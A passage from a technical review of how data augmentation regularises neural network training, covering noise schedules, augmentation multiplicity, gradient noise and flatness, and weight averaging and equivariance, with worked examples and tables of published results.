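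The result is most interesting for overparameterised models. The earlier training set has one example, $x=(2,1)$ with label 5. The weights $(3,-1)$ fit the label exactly, so unaugmented gradient descent starting there never moves, although the smallest-norm fit is $(2,1)$. The difference between the two, $(1,-2)$, is perpendicular to $x$ and so doesn't affect the output on the training example. Input noise of constant variance 1 removes this component, but the weights then settle at about $(1.67,0.83)$, where the output is 4.17 instead of 5. To reach $(2,1)$, the noise must last long enough to remove the perpendicular component and then fade so that the model can fit the label.

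At each step, the average hidden component shrinks by a fraction proportional to $\eta_t\sigma_t^2$. It disappears only if these fractions add up to infinity, so the learning rate and the noise variance have a joint condition:

$$\sum_t\eta_t\sigma_t^2=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\eta_t^2\sigma_t^2<\infty$$

The second sum limits the randomness from the noise. If both quantities fade to zero and satisfy these conditions, the weights converge to the smallest-norm fit from any starting point. When training also samples small batches, the second condition becomes $\sum_t\eta_t^2<\infty$, because the choice of examples adds randomness that does not fade with $\sigma_t$. A similar theorem covers random projections, a simplified form of masking that keeps only the part of each input in a random subspace.

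The fastest guaranteed convergence comes from a learning rate that falls roughly as $t^{-2/3}$ and a noise variance that falls as $t^{-1/3}$. The distance to the smallest-norm fit then shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many steps. Hanin and Sun don't know whether this is the best possible rate.

The paper's simulations used 100 examples with 400 features, the same decaying learning rate and four noise schedules. Without noise, or with noise that decayed exponentially, the model fitted the labels but kept a hidden component. By the paper's formulas, the exponential schedule leaves more than half of that component on average. Constant noise removed the hidden component but spoiled the fit. Only noise that decayed slowly, as a power of time, removed the component and still let the model fit the labels.

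In the two-feature model with more examples than features, switching off the jitter erased its effect. Here the effect remains, because nothing in the data restores the hidden component once the noise has removed it. This may partly explain Golatkar and colleagues' finding that networks keep the benefit of augmentation after it stops. But the theorem is about where training ends up, and the smallest-norm fit does not always predict best. In this setting, the regularisation comes from the changed objective, and the randomness of the steps only hinders convergence.

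### More copies of each image

Hoffer et al. and Fort et al. tested the role of the noise in real networks by raising the augmentation multiplicity. This requires either a larger batch with the same number of distinct images or a batch of the same size with fewer distinct images. The table applies the variance formula to examples of each.

| Design | Distinct images | Copies of each | Batch size | Noise from images | Noise from copies |
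|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64 | 1 | 64 | $V_{\text{image}}/64$ | $V_{\text{copy}}/64$ |
| Growing batch | 64 | 10 | 640 | $V_{\text{image}}/64$ | $V_{\text{copy}}/640$ |
| Fixed batch | 16 | 4 | 64 | $V_{\text{image}}/16$ | $V_{\text{copy}}/64$ |
| Large ordinary batch | 640 | 1 | 640 | $V_{\text{image}}/640$ | $V_{\text{copy}}/640$ |

Hoffer and colleagues let the batch grow with the number of copies of each example and usually left the learning rate and number of epochs unchanged. Test accuracy rose on every image task they tried. A ResNet-44 with cutout went from 93.7 to 95.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 40 copies per image, and a ResNet-50 went from 76.3 to 76.9 per cent on ImageNet with four. Without cutout, the gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 93.1 to 93.8 per cent. They expected this because flips and crops allow only 162 versions of each image, and 40 copies cover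 many of them. For a language model whose only randomness was dropout, ten dropout patterns per example barely helped.

More copies also mean more gradient computations, which alone could explain the gain. Hoffer and colleagues therefore compared ten copies of 64 images with one copy of 640 images, training the second network for ten times as many epochs. Both networks saw every image equally often and took the same number of steps, but the one with ten copies was about half a percentage point more accurate. The two designs have the same value in the last column of the table but differ in the noise from images, and the design with more of this noise did better.

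Hoffer and colleagues base their explanation on stability. Near a solution that fits every example, stochastic gradient descent is sure to converge if the sharpest curvature of the loss on any single batch is below $2/\eta$. Suppose two batches have curvatures of 1 and 19 in the same direction, and the learning rate is 0.15, so the limit is about 13. Training on both batches together averages the curvature to 10 and is stable, while training on them in turn breaks the condition because 19 exceeds the limit. Larger batches can therefore settle at solutions that small batches would leave, and these solutions may predict worse. Ten augmented copies of one image have similar curvatures, so adding them to a batch evens out its curvature less than adding ten new images would.

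Fort and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why a large batch with several copies beats a small batch without them. They also retuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each multiplicity, which earlier work had not done. On CIFAR-100, with 64 distinct images in every batch, a Wide-ResNet reached 74.1 per cent accuracy with one copy of each image and 74.3 with 16, compared with 61.4 without augmentation. If noise from randomly chosen augmentations were responsible for this gain, using 16 copies, which reduces that noise to a sixteenth, should have removed much of it. Instead accuracy rose slightly, so nearly all the benefit comes from the changed objective. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 went from 77.9 per cent with one copy to 78.4 with eight.

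The evidence that noise from the copies is harmful is weaker than the evidence that it is unnecessary. The CIFAR-100 difference is 0.2 points, and the network with 16 copies computed eight times as many gradients at its best setting. At small learning rates, accuracy was similar for every number of copies tested. More copies helped by keeping training stable at larger learning rates, which also regularise.

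With a fixed batch size, each step takes the same amount of computation however many copies of each image are used, and the gains from extra copies were larger for big batches. With batches of 4,096, counting copies, the ResNet-50 reached 78.6 per cent accuracy using eight copies of each image and 77.3 using one. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 1,024, four copies gave 73.7 per cent and one copy gave 72.1, both after 400,000 steps. With batches of 64, the benefit levelled off at around four copies. Networks trained with more copies fitted the training images more slowly, as one would expect from a noisier gradient, but did better on the test set.

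The formula helps to explain this result, which seems odd at first because the fixed-batch design increases the total noise. In a batch of fixed size, raising $r$ multiplies the noise from images by $r$ and leaves the noise from copies unchanged. Fort and colleagues compare networks at equal "temperature", which they define as the learning rate times the multiplicity. At equal temperature the learning rate falls as $r$ rises, so the regularising effect of the image noise stays the same while that of the copy noise shrinks in proportion to $1/r$. Different multiplicities gave similar accuracy at low temperatures, but only high multiplicities remained stable at high temperatures, where they gave the best results.

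So the two papers agree that more copies per image can lower test error in either design, and that the noise that seems to help comes from choosing images. The penalty from finite steps doesn't predict this asymmetry, since it treats the two sources of noise alike and would add $V_{\text{copy}}$ to the regularising term. It is unclear whether rewarding agreement between copies of an image is less useful than rewarding agreement between images, or whether the approximation fails here.

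However, when Fort and colleagues trained for 512 epochs, far past the best stopping point, networks with fewer copies did better at equal temperature. The noise from copies can thus reduce overfitting in a network that trains for too long.

Fort and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme, spreading the copies over consecutive batches of the same images instead of placing them all in one batch. Moderate multiplicities still raised accuracy, but large ones lowered it. Putting the copies in one batch works better, perhaps because their noise then cancels within a single step.

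### Noise and flatness

Geiping and colleagues measured gradient noise directly while training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Every ten epochs, they recorded how far the gradients of random batches of 128 images scattered around their mean. They also measured flatness as the average distance they could move the trained weights in a random direction before the loss on unaugmented images reached 1. They scaled both measures to the size of the weights in each filter, because a batch-normalised network could otherwise look flatter just by having larger weights.

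Early in training, networks without augmentation had noisier gradients than those with it. Their noise then fell sharply as they began to overfit, because an image that the network already fits perfectly has almost no gradient. With random augmentation, the noise stayed higher. The table gives the noise at the end of training and the flatness of the result for four ways of supplying the copies.

| Copies | Flips and crops: noise | Flatness | TrivialAug with flips and crops: noise | Flatness |
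|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| A fresh copy each time | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Several fresh copies in one batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed copies, used separately | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed copies in every batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Noisier training gave flatter solutions, with a correlation of 0.98 between gradient noise late in training and flatness across these settings and four more with RandAugment. Geiping and colleagues conclude that random augmentation regularises by steering training towards flat solutions, a benefit beyond invariance.

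The link from flatness to accuracy is much weaker. Four fixed copies made with flips and crops gave a slightly sharper network than no augmentation, with a flatness of 10.1 against 11.4. Yet the same recipe was worth nearly three times as much data in the experiments that measured augmentation's value in extra images. Those experiments used CINIC-10, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gain of that size without any gain in flatness is hard to explain if flatness is what matters. Flips and crops also failed to increase flatness in a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, where both noise (46.4) and flatness (7.8) were the same as without augmentation.

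Putting several copies in the same batch lowered flatness in both columns, but Hoffer and colleagues and Fort and colleagues found that it raises accuracy. The results are compatible because flatness describes the shape of the solution and accuracy reflects its test error. Together, though, they undermine the inference from flatness to accuracy. Geiping and colleagues kept the learning-rate schedule fixed, whereas Fort and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each number of copies and found that more copies allowed larger rates. A larger learning rate might restore the lost flatness, and the inference might then hold, but these experiments did not measure that.

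Flatness and accuracy can also rise together for other reasons. Geiping and colleagues found that networks trained without augmentation became flatter when given more images, and that every augmentation led to a similar flatness on the largest datasets. For the weaker augmentations, flatness correlated strongly with the number of extra images that the augmentation was equivalent to. We would see this if flat solutions generalised better, but also if more varied data made networks both flatter and more accurate. The effect of late noise is similarly hard to isolate, because a network that can't fit all the distorted copies of its training images has large gradients at the end of training, so part of the extra noise comes from the changed objective.

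A correlation with flatness can therefore help predict which of several similar recipes will work. Showing that flatness causes the gain would require changing flatness while keeping the augmented objective fixed, and finding that accuracy follows. Raising the multiplicity is the closest test here, and accuracy moved in the opposite direction from flatness.

### Averaging the weights of one run

Noise from the choice of batches keeps the weights moving even at the end of training. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from many late steps and uses the result as the final network. Huang and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether this makes networks trained on augmented data more equivariant, and whether the increase is larger than the general gain in accuracy would suggest.

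The one-weight network $e^{du}$ shows why it might. Suppose the label is 1 for both $u=1$ and $u=-1$, so the invariant weight $d=0$ is also the best one. Late in training the weight might take the values 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The last value gives outputs of 0.82 and 1.22 for the two inputs, but the average of the four values is 0, which gives 1 for both.

Huang and colleagues model the end of training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion pulled back towards one point by a restoring force. They assume that this point is a minimum of the loss with equivariant weights. Under these assumptions, full augmentation gives the curvature of the loss and the noise the same symmetry as the augmentations. Motion along equivariant directions in weight space is then independent of motion along the others, so the two can be compared.

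For classification near a well-fitted solution, the covariance of the gradient noise approximately equals the curvature matrix $H$. In suitable time units, a direction with curvature $\lambda$ then adds $\lambda/4$ to the expected loss at the last weights, but only $1/(2T)$ if the weights are averaged over a long time $T$. With $\lambda=2$ and $T=100$, averaging reduces this contribution from 0.5 to 0.005. The reduction factor, $\lambda T/2$, is largest in the most sharply curved directions.

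Whether equivariance gains more than accuracy therefore depends on where the curvature lies. As $T$ grows, the ratio of the two gains approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H_\perp)/\dim_\perp}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\dim}$$

The numerator is the average curvature over the non-equivariant directions, and the denominator is the average over all directions. If three quarters of the directions are non-equivariant and account for 90 per cent of the total curvature, the ratio is 1.2. Huang and colleagues use the theory of very wide networks to bound the curvature in the equivariant directions, and find that equivariance improves by more than the general improvement explains.

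Besides infinite width, the argument assumes a finite group with full augmentation, continuous motion in place of the steps of stochastic gradient descent, and a quadratic approximation to the loss. The assumption about the minimum is the strongest. With a label of 4, the one-weight network settles near $d=1.32$ or $d=-1.32$, and its late weights all lie on one side. Averaging them gives a weight near that same value, which is no more invariant than before. Averaging an ensemble of separate runs would cancel the two sides.

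Huang and colleagues confirmed on a synthetic task that the bound holds for networks of finite width and changes as predicted with group size and averaging time. They then tested seven models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on five image datasets with discrete rotations and again found the extra gain in equivariance. They also found it when classifying molecules under three-dimensional rotations, a continuous group that the theory does not cover.
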